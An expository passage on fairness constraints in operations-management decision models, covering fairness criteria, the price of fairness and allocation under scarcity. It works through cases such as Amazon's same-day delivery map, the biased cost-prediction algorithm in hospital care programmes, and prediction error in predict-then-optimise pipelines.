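# Fairness constraints for decision models in operations management: from prediction to matching markets, bandits and Markov decision processes

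## Prediction, prescription and what fairness means in each

A fairness constraint is a condition in a decision model that limits how differently the model's decisions treat people or groups. Operations management, the field that studies how organisations turn inputs into goods and services, uses decision models to allocate hospital resources, set prices, plan deliveries and schedule appointments. In many of these settings demand exceeds supply, so serving one person means not serving another.

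Most work on "algorithmic fairness" comes from machine learning and deals mainly with models that predict. Operations research, the mathematical study of decision-making, has its own literature on how to divide a limited resource. A fair decision model usually needs ideas from both fields.

### Predictive and prescriptive models

A predictive model estimates an unknown quantity, such as need, demand or risk. A prescriptive model chooses an action by optimising an objective subject to constraints. For example, a hospital may have a care programme that gives extra support to patients with complicated illnesses, but more patients than places. A predictive model uses each patient's record to estimate the probability that the patient would benefit. A prescriptive model then uses these probabilities to choose which patients to enrol. Running the two in sequence is called predict-then-optimise.

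For the care programme the second step is short. Let pᵢ be the predicted probability that patient i benefits, let zᵢ equal 1 if patient i gets a place and 0 otherwise, and let C be the number of places. The hospital then solves:

maximise p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + … + pₙzₙ

subject to z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ ≤ C, with each zᵢ equal to 0 or 1

The first line is the objective, the expected number of enrolled patients who benefit, and the second is the capacity constraint. The z's are the decision variables. The solution is to rank patients by their probability of benefiting and enrol from the top until the places run out. A fairness constraint would be another line under the capacity constraint.

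Bertsimas and Kallus (2014), in *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics*, formulate the general problem as choosing a feasible decision z, after observing data x, to minimise the expected cost E[c(z; Y) | X = x], where Y is still unknown. They also show that an accurate forecast can lead to a poor decision. In their simulated example, a firm stocks five warehouses to serve twelve locations and pays more for anything it has to produce at the last minute. If the firm plans for its single best forecast of demand, its costs settle above the achievable minimum however much data it collects, because the plan ignores the uncertainty that remains after forecasting. The care programme does not have this problem. Because its objective is linear, the probabilities are the only information about patients needed to optimise the allocation, but they are not enough to determine whether it is fair.

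### Three criteria for comparing groups

Suppose each patient belongs to one of two groups, a or b, and let A be the patient's group. Let Y = 1 mean that the patient would truly benefit from the programme. Three fairness criteria recur in the literature. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) reviews all three for an operations audience, under slightly different names.

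Demographic parity requires that each group receives the resource at the same average rate:

P(z = 1 | A = a) = P(z = 1 | A = b)

An auditor can check this criterion without knowing anyone's outcome. But because it doesn't use outcomes, it also doesn't account for whether the people who got places were the ones who would benefit.

Equal opportunity requires that, among people who truly need or merit the resource, each group receives it at the same rate:

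P(z = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(z = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

It is one half of a stricter criterion, equalised odds, which asks for equal rates among people with Y = 0 as well.

Calibration concerns the score and not the decision. Among people with a predicted probability p, a fraction p should turn out positive, whichever group they belong to:

P(Y = 1 | score = p, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | score = p, A = b) = p

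An invented example shows how the three interact. Each group has 100 patients, the programme has 70 places, and the scores are perfectly calibrated. In group a, 50 patients have a score of 0.8, 30 have 0.5 and 20 have 0.2. In group b, the corresponding numbers of patients are 20, 30 and 50. We would therefore expect 59 patients in group a and 41 in group b to benefit from the programme.

| Rule for filling 70 places | Places, a and b | Share of true beneficiaries reached, a and b | Expected beneficiaries enrolled |
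|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 50 and 20 | 68% and 39% | 56.0 |
| Demographic parity | 35 and 35 | 47% and 57% | 51.5 |
| Equal opportunity (nearest whole places) | 39 and 31 | 53% and 52% | 52.7 |

The scores in the first row are exactly calibrated, yet the selection reaches two thirds of the people who would benefit in one group and well under half in the other. Demographic parity closes the gap in places, but people who would benefit are then more likely to be selected in the group that was previously behind. The example also shows that calibration and predictive parity are different criteria, although De-Arteaga and colleagues treat them as one. Predictive parity requires that the same fraction of *selected* people turn out positive in each group. Under the demographic parity rule, that fraction is 80% in group a and 67% in group b, although every score remains calibrated.

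De-Arteaga and colleagues report from earlier proofs that demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity are in general mutually exclusive when the share of people with Y = 1 differs between groups, so a better allocation cannot remove all the conflicts between them. The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending. Critics correctly pointed out that it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones, and its developer correctly replied that a given score meant the same thing for both groups. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest choosing between the criteria by first asking whether the decision hands out a good or a burden. With a good, such as a place in the care programme, the error to worry about is that a deserving person misses out, and equal opportunity equalises the rate of this error across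 groups.

### Where fair machine learning intervenes

Machine learning researchers have developed fairness methods that adjust the data before training, the training objective, or the outputs after training.

Pre-processing changes the data. The hospital could resample its records so that patients from the smaller group count for more, or transform them to hide information that correlates with group membership.

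In-processing changes what the training procedure optimises. The modeller either adds a constraint, so that the procedure considers only models that meet the fairness criterion, or adds a penalty to the loss function for violating it. A penalty only discourages violations, but it keeps the loss easier to minimise with standard gradient methods. De-Arteaga and colleagues illustrate the approach with the "80 percent rule" from American employment practice, under which the selection rate for women should be at least 80 percent of the rate for men. However, the formula they print caps the absolute difference between the two rates at 0.8, so a firm that hired 80 percent of its male applicants and no women would satisfy it. The rule concerns the ratio of the rates, so the constraint should be (rate for women) ≥ 0.8 × (rate for men).

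Post-processing adjusts a trained model's outputs without changing the model, for example by rescaling the scores or setting a different cut-off for each group.

All of these methods target either the prediction or a decision made by comparing the prediction with a cut-off. In the care programme, the number of places determines the cut-off, which moves whenever a place opens or the pool of patients changes. A model that passes a fairness test at one cut-off may fail it at the next. This is one of several reasons why fair predictions do not guarantee fair decisions.

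### The operations research tradition and the price of fairness

Operations researchers instead start with the people or firms that have a claim on a resource. They assign each party a utility, a number for how much it gains from an allocation, and ask how the gains are distributed. The parties need not be demographic groups. In one case that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite, they are airlines that must reschedule flights because of bad weather. The plan with the lowest total cost puts more of that cost on some airlines than on others, and a plan that avoids disproportionate shares costs more overall. Other applications include organ transplantation and appointment scheduling. One common standard is max-min fairness, which makes the worst-off party as well off as possible and belongs to a wider family of welfare functions.

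This approach can work without a list of protected groups, but it requires the utilities, which De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that real organisations rarely know.

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, describe the underlying task as designing the "right" objective when a decision-maker cares about both efficiency and fairness. To make that choice it helps to know what fairness costs, and for this the field uses the price of fairness, the share of the best achievable total benefit that is lost when a fairness requirement applies:

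price of fairness = (B* − B_fair) / B*

B* is the largest total benefit that the capacity constraint allows, and B_fair is the largest total when the fairness constraint also applies. In the care programme, B* is 56. Demographic parity reduces the total by 8%, to 51.5, and equal opportunity reduces it by about 6%, to 52.7.

Imposing demographic parity can also leave the expected total unchanged. If the same programme had only 40 places, 70 patients with a score of 0.8 would compete for them, and any 40 of those patients would give the same expected total of 32. Giving 20 places to each group would satisfy demographic parity, but without the constraint an optimiser might just as well return 40 patients from group a. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out more generally that optimisation problems often have several equally good solutions that differ greatly in fairness, and that a fairer one is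 unlikely to be chosen unless the formulation includes fairness.

A positive price of fairness may also be misleading, because the formula measures benefit with the same estimates that the optimiser used. Suppose the hospital's scores understate the needs of group b. The formula will then overstate the price of the constrained allocation, which enrols more patients who benefit than the hospital thinks. De-Arteaga and colleagues list four conditions that must hold before anyone can claim an inherent trade-off: a strictly convex utility function, no sampling bias in the data, an objective that matches what the organisation wants, and no feedback from today's decisions to tomorrow's utility. In practice, at least one of these will often fail, so a reported price of fairness is best read as a price under the model's assumptions.

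### Amazon's same-day delivery

In April 2016, Bloomberg compared the ZIP codes where Amazon offered free same-day delivery with US census data. In Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington, according to GeekWire's account, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in an area with the service. In New York, the service left out the Bronx. In Boston, it left out three ZIP codes that make up Roxbury, a mainly Black neighbourhood, but covered the areas on every side.

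Bloomberg found no evidence that Amazon had used race. An Amazon vice president told the agency, "Demographics play no role in it. Zero," according to Boston magazine's *Amazon Offers Same-Day Delivery Everywhere in Boston—Except Roxbury*. The company said it considered the distance to its nearest warehouse, local demand, the number of members of Prime (its paid subscription) and whether its carriers could deliver until nine in the evening. MIT Technology Review's *Amazon Prime or Amazon Redline?* (2016) reported Amazon's reply that excluded areas typically had too few Prime members to justify sending the vans, and that service would follow if more neighbours joined.

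The decision variables were which ZIP codes to serve, and the objective favored places with many paying members near a warehouse. In segregated cities, membership and distance to a warehouse vary with race, so the result did too, even though race was not in the data. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that omitting a sensitive attribute is neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding unequal outcomes. Including one can even help. For example, a hiring model with data on which applicants were the first in their family to finish college can account for a given grade average meaning something different for them.

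The case also shows that improving the forecast does not always fix such problems. Amazon's membership counts may have been accurate, and more accurate counts would have produced the same map. The map changed because Amazon in effect put a constraint on the decision. *Amazon Bows To Pressure To Bring Same-Day Deliveries To Poor Areas* (Vanian, 2016) reports that in May 2016 the company promised to serve every ZIP code in the 27 cities where it offered the service. The constraint added costs, since Amazon said it first had to hire more delivery staff.

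In a related dispute, the attorney general of Washington, D.C., sued Amazon in 2024 for secretly excluding two ZIP codes from its in-house delivery service. About 48,000 Prime members lived there, according to the DC Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon*. Both ZIP codes are predominantly Black, according to ABC News' *Lawsuit*, which also carried Amazon's response that it had offered to work with the city on crime and safety there. Amazon ended the exclusion in April 2026 and agreed in October to pay $8.25 million in refunds and penalties, according to the official statement that the blogger Prince Of Petworth (2026) reprinted in *DC AG*. The suit rested on consumer protection law, and the settlement regulates what Amazon tells customers, not where it delivers. The company may still exclude areas in future if customers can make an informed choice about their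 membership.

### The gap and the response to it

In their 2022 review, De-Arteaga and colleagues observed that most fairness methods had been built for predictive models and that no general-purpose framework existed for prescriptive ones. Their research agenda therefore called for fairness constraints tailored to each type of optimisation problem. Their examples included matching markets, which pair people with places or with each other; bandits, which learn by trial which action works best; and Markov decision processes, which model sequences of decisions where each one affects the next situation. Fair versions of bandits and Markov decision processes already existed, but in classic forms without the budgets and resource limits of operations problems. Fairness in scheduling and routing was still largely an open problem.

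A single template for fairness constraints would not suit every decision problem. The care programme fills its places once, from a complete list of patients with known scores. If patients arrive one at a time, a rate such as P(z = 1 | A = a) is not known until the last patient has arrived. If the hospital is still learning who benefits, it does not yet know which patients have Y = 1. And if enrolment changes a patient's later health, a requirement that groups have "the same rate" must specify when the rate is measured.

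The field has since given fairness much attention, at least in its statements of purpose. Kulkarni, Brero and colleagues (2025), in *Making a Case for Research Collaboration Between Artificial Intelligence and Operations Research*, report on three workshops held between 2021 and 2024. They want fairness to be a first-class concern in both predictive and prescriptive models, from data collection to validation, and they list shared benchmark datasets among the things still to be built. Corbett, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity, Equity and Inclusion and Operations Management*, a joint article by twenty scholars, point out that any allocation model requires a choice between equal shares for everyone and larger shares for those in greater need.

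Most of the technical work has addressed one problem at a time, as predicted in the 2022 agenda. *A Predictive-Prescriptive Analytics Framework for Fair Computed Tomography Scheduling* (2026) schedules follow-up scans in emergency radiology with two kinds of fairness in mind, timely access for patients and an even reporting workload for radiologists. Its solution method relies partly on a mathematical shortcut that shrinks the search. *The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection* (2026) identifies an implementation cost that earlier work had left out. This cost is separate from the operational loss measured by the price of fairness, and it depends on how the modeller specifies the fairness requirement.

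## Why a fair prediction does not make a fair decision

The hospital's care programme in effect enrols everyone whose predicted probability is above a cut-off, which is about the simplest possible prescriptive model. De-Arteaga and colleagues treat fairness as a property of decisions, because it concerns who receives goods and burdens. The distinction between predictions and decisions matters even for a simple cut-off, and it matters more when places are scarce, the predictions contain errors, or the model predicts the wrong quantity.

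### Why the cut-offs differ between groups

Suppose for now that places are unlimited but that each one costs c, measured in successful enrolments. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, write the expected value of a decision rule as

E[z(p − c)]

where p is a person's probability of having Y = 1, and z is 1 if the rule selects that person. Without a fairness constraint, the best rule selects everyone with p ≥ c. Group membership does not enter the formula, so the cut-off is the same for everyone.

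Demographic parity requires the rule to select the same fraction r of each group. Whatever r is, the best choice within a group is the people with the highest scores, so the group's cut-off is the score that separates its top fraction r from the rest. Groups with different score distributions will therefore generally have different cut-offs. At the best value of r, the cut-offs average out to the cost:

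(share of a in the population × cut-off for a) + (share of b × cut-off for b) = c

Unless the two cut-offs are equal, one is above the cost c and the other is below it. The rule then selects some people in one group whose expected benefit is less than the cost, and rejects some people in the other group whose expected benefit exceeds it.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that the solution has the same form when the number of places is fixed. In the earlier example with 70 places, demographic parity enrolled patients from group b with a score of 0.5 and turned away 15 patients from group a with a score of 0.8. Equal opportunity leads to the same kind of rule. Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced that criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) and satisfied it by applying a different cut-off to each group's scores.

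*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of diabetes screening, where doctors should screen a patient whose risk is above 1.5%. At that cut-off they would screen 76% of White patients, 88% of Black patients, 90% of Hispanic patients and 93% of Asian patients, or about 85% overall. To screen 85% of every group, they would have to lower the cut-off for White patients and raise it for the others. This would harm some patients in every group, because some White patients would have a test that is not worth taking and some patients in the other groups would miss a test that is.

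This argument assumes there are enough tests for everyone. When a hospital runs out of places, patients just below the cut-off would also have benefited, and moving a place from one group to another helps one person at the expense of someone else.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the effects of equalising a burden, detention before trial, across racial groups. Using records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, they compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants. A rule with a single risk cut-off for everyone detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among defendants who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white ones. Equalising the overall detention rates raised violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 9%, and 17% of the people detained were then low-risk defendants whom the single cut-off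 would have released. Equalising the rates among people who did not reoffend raised violent crime by an estimated 7%. They counted a defendant as reoffending if the police arrested them for a violent crime within two years, so any bias in policing would affect these estimates.

A single cut-off holds everyone to the same standard, which is one important idea of equality. But it rarely gives equal results, because even groups with the same average risk can differ greatly in how many people are above the cut-off, and those people can also differ in their average risk. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) proves that, for some scores that are calibrated in every group, no useful single cut-off achieves predictive parity. For example, suppose that one group's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the other group's scores become steadily more common towards 1. With a cut-off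 of 0.5, 75% of the people selected from the first group turn out positive, against 78% from the second.

### The best available trade-offs

Many organisations want to reduce a gap without closing it. The options worth considering form the Pareto frontier, the set of rules for which any gain in fairness reduces the benefit. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) characterises this frontier for yes-or-no decisions. It proves that every rule on the frontier applies a cut-off to the probabilities in each group, and that the cut-offs generally differ between groups. The result covers partial equality, full equality and max-min fairness, and it holds for pre-processing, in-processing and post-processing. It does not cover criteria that combine two measures, such as equalised odds.

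Some of these cut-offs are upper limits, so the rule selects the people with the lowest probabilities. Wilms and Heitz give an example with a treatment that helps people who have a disease but has severe side effects for people who do not. The decision-maker gains 1 from treating a sick patient and loses 0.5 from treating a healthy one, so without a constraint it treats everyone whose probability of being sick is above one third. A treated patient gains 1 if sick and loses 1 if healthy. The fairness constraint limits the difference between the two groups' average welfare. When that limit is below about 0.18, the best rule treats the patients in group 1 who are least likely to be sick.

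This happens because group 1 starts out better off. The most efficient way to close the gap includes making its members worse off, by treating healthy people and withholding the drug from those who probably need it. A max-min requirement would not have this effect, since harming the better-off group does not help the worst-off one. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, also finds that some constraints meant to improve fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

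A model can approximate different cut-offs for different groups even without access to the protected attribute. Wilms and Heitz ran an existing in-processing method on US census data without giving it the attribute. When they chose a solution with a smaller gap in selection rates, the model's decisions approximated a lower cut-off for one group and a higher one for the other. This was possible because other features correlate with group membership. This is only one example, but if explicit group cut-offs count as discrimination, it is unclear how the law should treat a model that learns them indirectly.

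### How scarce places can exclude a whole group

Patients in the care programme compete for the same places, whereas screening one more person for diabetes need not take a test away from anyone else. In the programme, a group can lose places simply because the hospital knows less about its members.

Suppose that groups A and B have 100 patients each, that 20 patients in each group need the programme, and that there are 20 places. The hospital has detailed records for group A. It gives 20 of those patients a score of 0.8 and the other 80 a score of 0.05. Its records for group B are too poor for it to tell patients apart, so it gives everyone in group B a score of 0.2. The scores are calibrated in both groups, since 20 × 0.8 + 80 × 0.05 = 20 and 100 × 0.2 = 20.

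| Rule for filling 20 places | Places, A and B | People in need served, A and B | Total served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 20 and 0 | 16 and 0 | 16 |
| Demographic parity | 10 and 10 | 8 and 2 | 10 |
| Equal opportunity | 4 and 16 | 3.2 and 3.2 | 6.4 |

Group B has just as many people in need as group A, but the optimiser gives every place to group A because nobody in group B has a high score.

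Demographic parity gives each group 10 places and reduces the total benefit by 37.5%. Equal opportunity reduces it by 60%. Both groups have 20 people in need, so equal opportunity requires the programme to serve the same number of people in need from each group, which means 0.8 × (places for A) must equal 0.2 × (places for B). Group B therefore gets 16 of the 20 places, and 12.8 of those are expected to go to people who do not need them.

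The result also depends on capacity. With the same scores but 120 places, the optimiser would enrol the 20 high scorers in group A and then everyone in group B, which had no places before. The four people in need among the rest of group A would not get a place.

Gaps in information like this are common. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention questionnaires that ask about a "red rash", which predicts illness only for some skin colours. A decision-maker could also create such a gap on purpose. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release all white defendants and detains anyone with a risk above 30%. In both groups, 20% reoffend. The official uses prior arrests to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores prior arrests for white defendants and gives them all a risk of 20%. The scores are calibrated and the cut-off is the same for everyone, yet the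 official detains only Black defendants. A calibration test would not reveal this discrimination, so an auditor would have to check whether the model ignored available information.

### The price of fairness under scarcity

*Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) studies this problem in general. It describes the information gap as "tail dominance", which means that for any cut-off above some score, a larger share of group A than of group B is over the cut-off. If this condition holds and the places go to people in that score range, max-min fairness gives group B at least as high a rate of places as group A, where a group's utility is the number of people served relative to group size. When both groups have the same rate of need, equal opportunity requires the same allocation. In the example, both criteria therefore give most of the places to the group the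 hospital knows less about.

Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that the price of fairness, measured as the best total divided by the fair total, can be unbounded for both criteria. In the example, this ratio is 16 / 6.4 = 2.5. Now suppose that each group has 1,000 patients but still only 20 people in need. Group A still has 20 patients with a score of 0.8, while everyone in group B has a score of 0.02. The optimiser still serves 16 people in need. Equal opportunity gives group B about 19.5 of the 20 places and serves fewer than one person in need, so the ratio is about 20. As group B's scores fall further, the ratio rises without limit and the share of benefit lost approaches 100%.

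They propose two alternatives with a bounded price. Normalised proportional fairness maximises the sum, over groups, of

(group's share of the population) × log(people served per member of the group)

The logarithm falls steeply as a group's benefit approaches zero and rises more and more slowly as the benefit grows. Bachmat and Livni Navon show that the formula is equivalent to the logarithm of the total benefit minus a penalty that grows as the groups' shares of the benefit move away from their shares of the population. In the example, equal opportunity has no penalty and a value of log 6.4, or 1.86. An equal split has a penalty of 0.22 but a higher value, log 10 − 0.22 = 2.08. For two groups of equal size, choosing by this formula always keeps at least half of the best total, apart from any calibration error.

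Their other proposal, achievable equal opportunity, changes the denominator to the number of people in need the programme could have reached in each group if that group had received every place. The programme must reach the same fraction of that number in each group. In the example, the achievable numbers are 16 for group A and 4 for group B. Giving each group ten places reaches 8 of the 16 and 2 of the 4, which is half in each group, so the allocation satisfies the criterion and serves 10 people in need.

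With m groups, achievable equal opportunity keeps at least 1/m of the best possible total benefit. With two groups, for example, if each gets half the places and fills them with its highest scorers, it gets at least half the benefit it could have achieved with all the places. This guarantee does not depend on the sizes of the groups, whereas demographic parity could lose close to 90% of the benefit if nearly all the high scorers were in a group with 10% of the population. The guarantee weakens as the number of groups grows, and with ten groups it is only a tenth of the best possible total.

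A more basic objection to achievable equal opportunity is that it takes the hospital's poor records for group B as given. Bachmat and Livni Navon argue that people whom no allocation could reach should not affect the fairness requirement, but those people still need the programme. In the example, a person in need has a 40% chance of getting a place if they are in group A and a 10% chance if they are in group B, yet this satisfies the criterion. The criterion is a reasonable way to allocate this year's places, but it gives the hospital no reason to improve its records for group B.

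### Prediction errors survive the constraint

The scores so far have been calibrated, but real predictions often are not. The optimiser can apply a fairness constraint only to these predictions, because the true outcomes are not yet known. Osei (2026), in *Fairness Under Prediction Error in Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines*, studies what happens to demographic parity then.

Osei's model divides a budget C among n people. Person i has a predicted value ŷᵢ and receives a fraction zᵢ of a full share:

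maximise ŷ₁z₁ + ŷ₂z₂ + … + ŷₙzₙ

subject to z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ ≤ C, with each zᵢ between 0 and 1, and gap(ŷ, z) = 0

The gap is the average benefit in group 1 minus the average benefit in group 0, where a person's benefit is their value times their fraction. This version of demographic parity therefore equalises benefits rather than places. The enforced gap, which the constraint sets to zero, is computed from the predictions ŷ. The true gap is computed for the same allocation from the true values y.

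The smallest case has one person in each group and a budget of 1. Suppose the predictions are 2 for the person in group 0 and 1 for the person in group 1. To equalise predicted benefits, the optimiser gives them 1/3 and 2/3 of the budget, so each has a predicted benefit of 2/3. Now suppose the true values are 2 and 1.5. The true benefits are 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 and 1.5 × 2/3 = 1, so the true gap is 1/3 in favour of group 1. (Osei's printed formula for this case has the opposite sign to the definition of the gap.) Because the prediction for the person in group 1 was too low, the constraint gave that person more of the budget than was needed to equalise true benefits.

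Osei then simulated larger populations. About 30% of people were in group 1, with an average true value of 1.4, against 2.0 in group 0, and the budget covered 30% of the population. Each prediction was the true value plus random noise of size σ. With no noise, the true gap was close to zero. It grew almost in proportion to σ at first and then levelled off, following the curve

size of true gap ≈ 0.1545 × (1 − e^(−σ/3.90))

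The gap should level off because, when the predictions are almost pure noise, the optimiser gives both groups resources at nearly the same rate, 30%, whatever their true values. The gap then approaches 0.3 × (2.0 − 1.4) = 0.18, slightly above the fitted ceiling.

With σ = 0.5, the average gap stayed between about 0.013 and 0.016 as the population grew from 500 to 8,000, although the results varied less between simulations. An auditor who sees a true gap in a small programme therefore shouldn't assume that it will disappear in a larger one.

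Osei's test on real data used the incomes of White and Black respondents in the 2018 census survey. A model predicted income from characteristics other than race, and the optimiser then allocated the budget using those predictions. Osei repeated the procedure with ten different splits of the data in each state.

| | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| True gap without the constraint | $19,112 | $16,357 |
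| True gap with the constraint | $6,577 | $5,846 |
| Share of the disparity left | 34.4% | 35.7% |

In both states, the constraint removed about two thirds of the disparity, and the rest still favoured White respondents. The constraint had set the gap in predictions to zero, so someone who looked only at the predictions would have concluded that the problem was solved. The task is artificial because it directs the budget towards people with the highest incomes. It tests the mechanism but does not estimate how large the gap would be in an aid programme.

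Osei attributes the remaining gap to prediction error in general. A more specific explanation is that the predictions were not calibrated within each group. In one California split, the average error over everyone was only about $15. But if the predicted benefits are equal and the true benefits are not, the model must have overestimated the incomes of funded Black respondents relative to those of funded White respondents. This is plausible for a model that does not use race, if Black respondents earn less than White respondents with the same recorded characteristics. The simulated predictions have a similar flaw. Noise often raised the highest predictions, so the true values for those people tend to be closer to their group's average. The error is systematic in both experiments, so a larger population does not remove it.

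### Predicting the wrong thing

A prediction can also be accurate and calibrated for the wrong quantity. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied the best-known case, a real version of the care programme in which a large American hospital used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for extra support. The algorithm automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

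The hospital wanted to find patients with complex health needs, but the algorithm predicted medical costs instead. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so by that test it was close to fair. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, costs in the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

However, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest barriers to access and lower trust in the health system as possible reasons. As a result, a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8.

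Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients of both races at the cut-off were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A fairness constraint on the decision would not have fixed this. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those identified, so demographic parity would have reduced the number of places they received. Equal opportunity would also have failed if the hospital had defined Y as having high costs, because people who need care but do not get it have low costs. The constraint uses the same inputs as the optimiser, so it does not correct errors in them.

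Human review did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, while choosing those with the most predicted chronic illnesses within each band would have given 26.9%.

Changing the target worked much better. The researchers trained new models on the same data, still without race, to predict different outcomes. The highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted total costs and 26.7% Black when it predicted active chronic illnesses. The choice of target made much less difference to standard measures of performance. The patients ranked highest by the cost model accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for those ranked highest by the illness model.

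The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own national data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health and costs, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. Researchers have since tried to find such problems earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a tool called AEquity on the same choice of target, costs or illnesses, and reports that the tool can identify the less biased one from a sample of 1,024 patients.

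Even the number of chronic illnesses is only a proxy for how much a patient would gain from the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues note that places should go to the patients who will gain most, and that health systems assume these are the sickest. If the programme cannot help some very sick patients, a perfect prediction of illness would still send places to the wrong people.

### What fair prediction still contributes

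Good predictions remain essential, and calibration within each group is especially useful. If predictions are calibrated in this way and an allocation depends only on them and on group membership, its expected benefit is the same whether the modeller computes it from the predictions or from the outcomes. The true gap in benefit between groups therefore equals the gap the constraint enforces, apart from chance. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove a version of this result that allows for small calibration errors.

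A hospital with calibrated scores can therefore set its group cut-offs without waiting for new outcome data, as long as its decisions do not change the population that the scores describe. In Osei's census experiment, recalibrating the predictions separately for White and Black respondents should remove much of the remaining gap. Osei did not try this, but the race data it requires are available, since the optimiser already uses them to compute the gap. Other forms of fairness in prediction offer less assurance. For example, equal training loss across groups does not guarantee fair prices.

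An organisation can also use the scores to see which combinations of benefit and fairness it can achieve. Wilms and Heitz show that, for the yes-or-no decisions they study, the frontier of these combinations depends on the distribution of probabilities in each group and on the chosen measures of benefit and fairness. An auditor who can estimate these distributions can check whether a fairer rule would have achieved the same benefit, without building a new predictor for each individual. In discrimination cases, courts similarly consider whether a less discriminatory alternative was available.

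But calibrated scores can still be uninformative, as they were for group B. If the hospital improved its records until group B also had 20 patients with a score of 0.8 and 80 with a score of 0.05, it could give each group 10 places and serve 16 people in need. It would then satisfy both demographic parity and equal opportunity without serving fewer people in need.

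## Choosing what to equalise and how to write it down

Before writing a fairness constraint, a modeller must decide whose benefit counts, which quantity to compare, whether to compare groups or individuals, and how to express the comparison mathematically. Each decision can change who gets the resource.

### What to compare, and between whom

In the United States, missing a court date can lead to an arrest warrant and then jail, and some people miss theirs because they have no transport. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, modelled how a public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, could allocate free rides to court. The obvious objective is to maximise the number of extra court appearances. They also describe an objective that values the ride itself, whether or not the client appears, and gives more weight to clients who often encounter the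 police, because an open warrant is more likely to put those clients in jail.

The next choice is which quantity to equalise. If the simulated office had a budget of $80,000 and maximised appearances, it would spend an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client. Vietnamese clients tend to live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. If the office equalised spending, the same money would still buy fewer rides for people who live farther away. Equalising rides would mean spending more per Vietnamese client than per white client. Equalising appearances would require estimating who would have missed court without a ride, which the office never observes for anyone who got one.

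Waiting time can matter more than access. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, give the example of traffic signals. The timing that minimises total delay can leave drivers on side streets waiting impractically long to cross a main road, although every driver eventually gets a green light.

Comparisons between groups also depend on how the modeller defines the groups. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite General Motors, whose hiring was biased against Black women. Neither the figures for women nor those for Black employees showed this, because the women it hired were mostly white office clerks and the Black employees it hired were mostly male factory workers.

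Individual fairness avoids the need for groups by requiring similar decisions for similar people:

difference between the decisions for i and j ≤ distance between i and j

The modeller then has to define the distance. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this difficult and often impossible in practice. Two patients with the same test results may differ in whether anyone at home can care for them, and someone has to decide whether they still count as similar.

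### Differences, ratios and floors

Suppose the modeller has chosen to compare selection rates between two groups, r₁ and r₂. A difference limit requires |r₁ − r₂| ≤ ε. A ratio limit requires the lower rate to be at least some fraction of the higher one. A floor requires each rate to reach a minimum, whatever the other rate is. The three forms can disagree about the same decisions:

| Selection rates | Difference of at most 10 points | Ratio of at least 0.8 | Floor of 30% |
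|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 75% | fails | passes | passes |
| 60% and 35% | fails | fails | passes |
| 12% and 4% | passes | fails | fails |

A limit on the difference between selection rates is lenient when few people get the resource, because two low rates cannot differ by much. The mistaken formula for the 80 percent rule, which limits the difference to 0.8, would even allow selection rates of 90% and 10%, a ratio of 0.11.

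A ratio limit has a different weakness. Its result depends on whether the modeller counts selections or rejections. Selection rates of 90% and 75% have a ratio of 0.83, but the same decisions give rejection rates of 10% and 25%, a ratio of 0.4. The difference is 15 percentage points either way.

All three forms are linear in the decision variables if the denominators, such as the group sizes, do not depend on the decision. A solver cannot use the absolute value directly, but the modeller can replace it with two constraints, r₁ − r₂ ≤ ε and r₂ − r₁ ≤ ε. Predictive parity is harder to write down because it compares success rates among the people selected. The number selected from each group depends on the decision, so the constraint divides one decision variable by another.

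### Welfare functions

A modeller can instead build fairness into the objective, with a function that gives more weight to people who have less. Let u₁, …, uₙ be the benefits of n parties. Max-min fairness maximises the smallest of them:

maximise min(u₁, …, uₙ)

If several allocations are equally good for the worst-off party, leximax compares them by how well the second worst-off does, then the third, and so on.

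Proportional fairness maximises the sum of the logarithms:

maximise log u₁ + … + log uₙ

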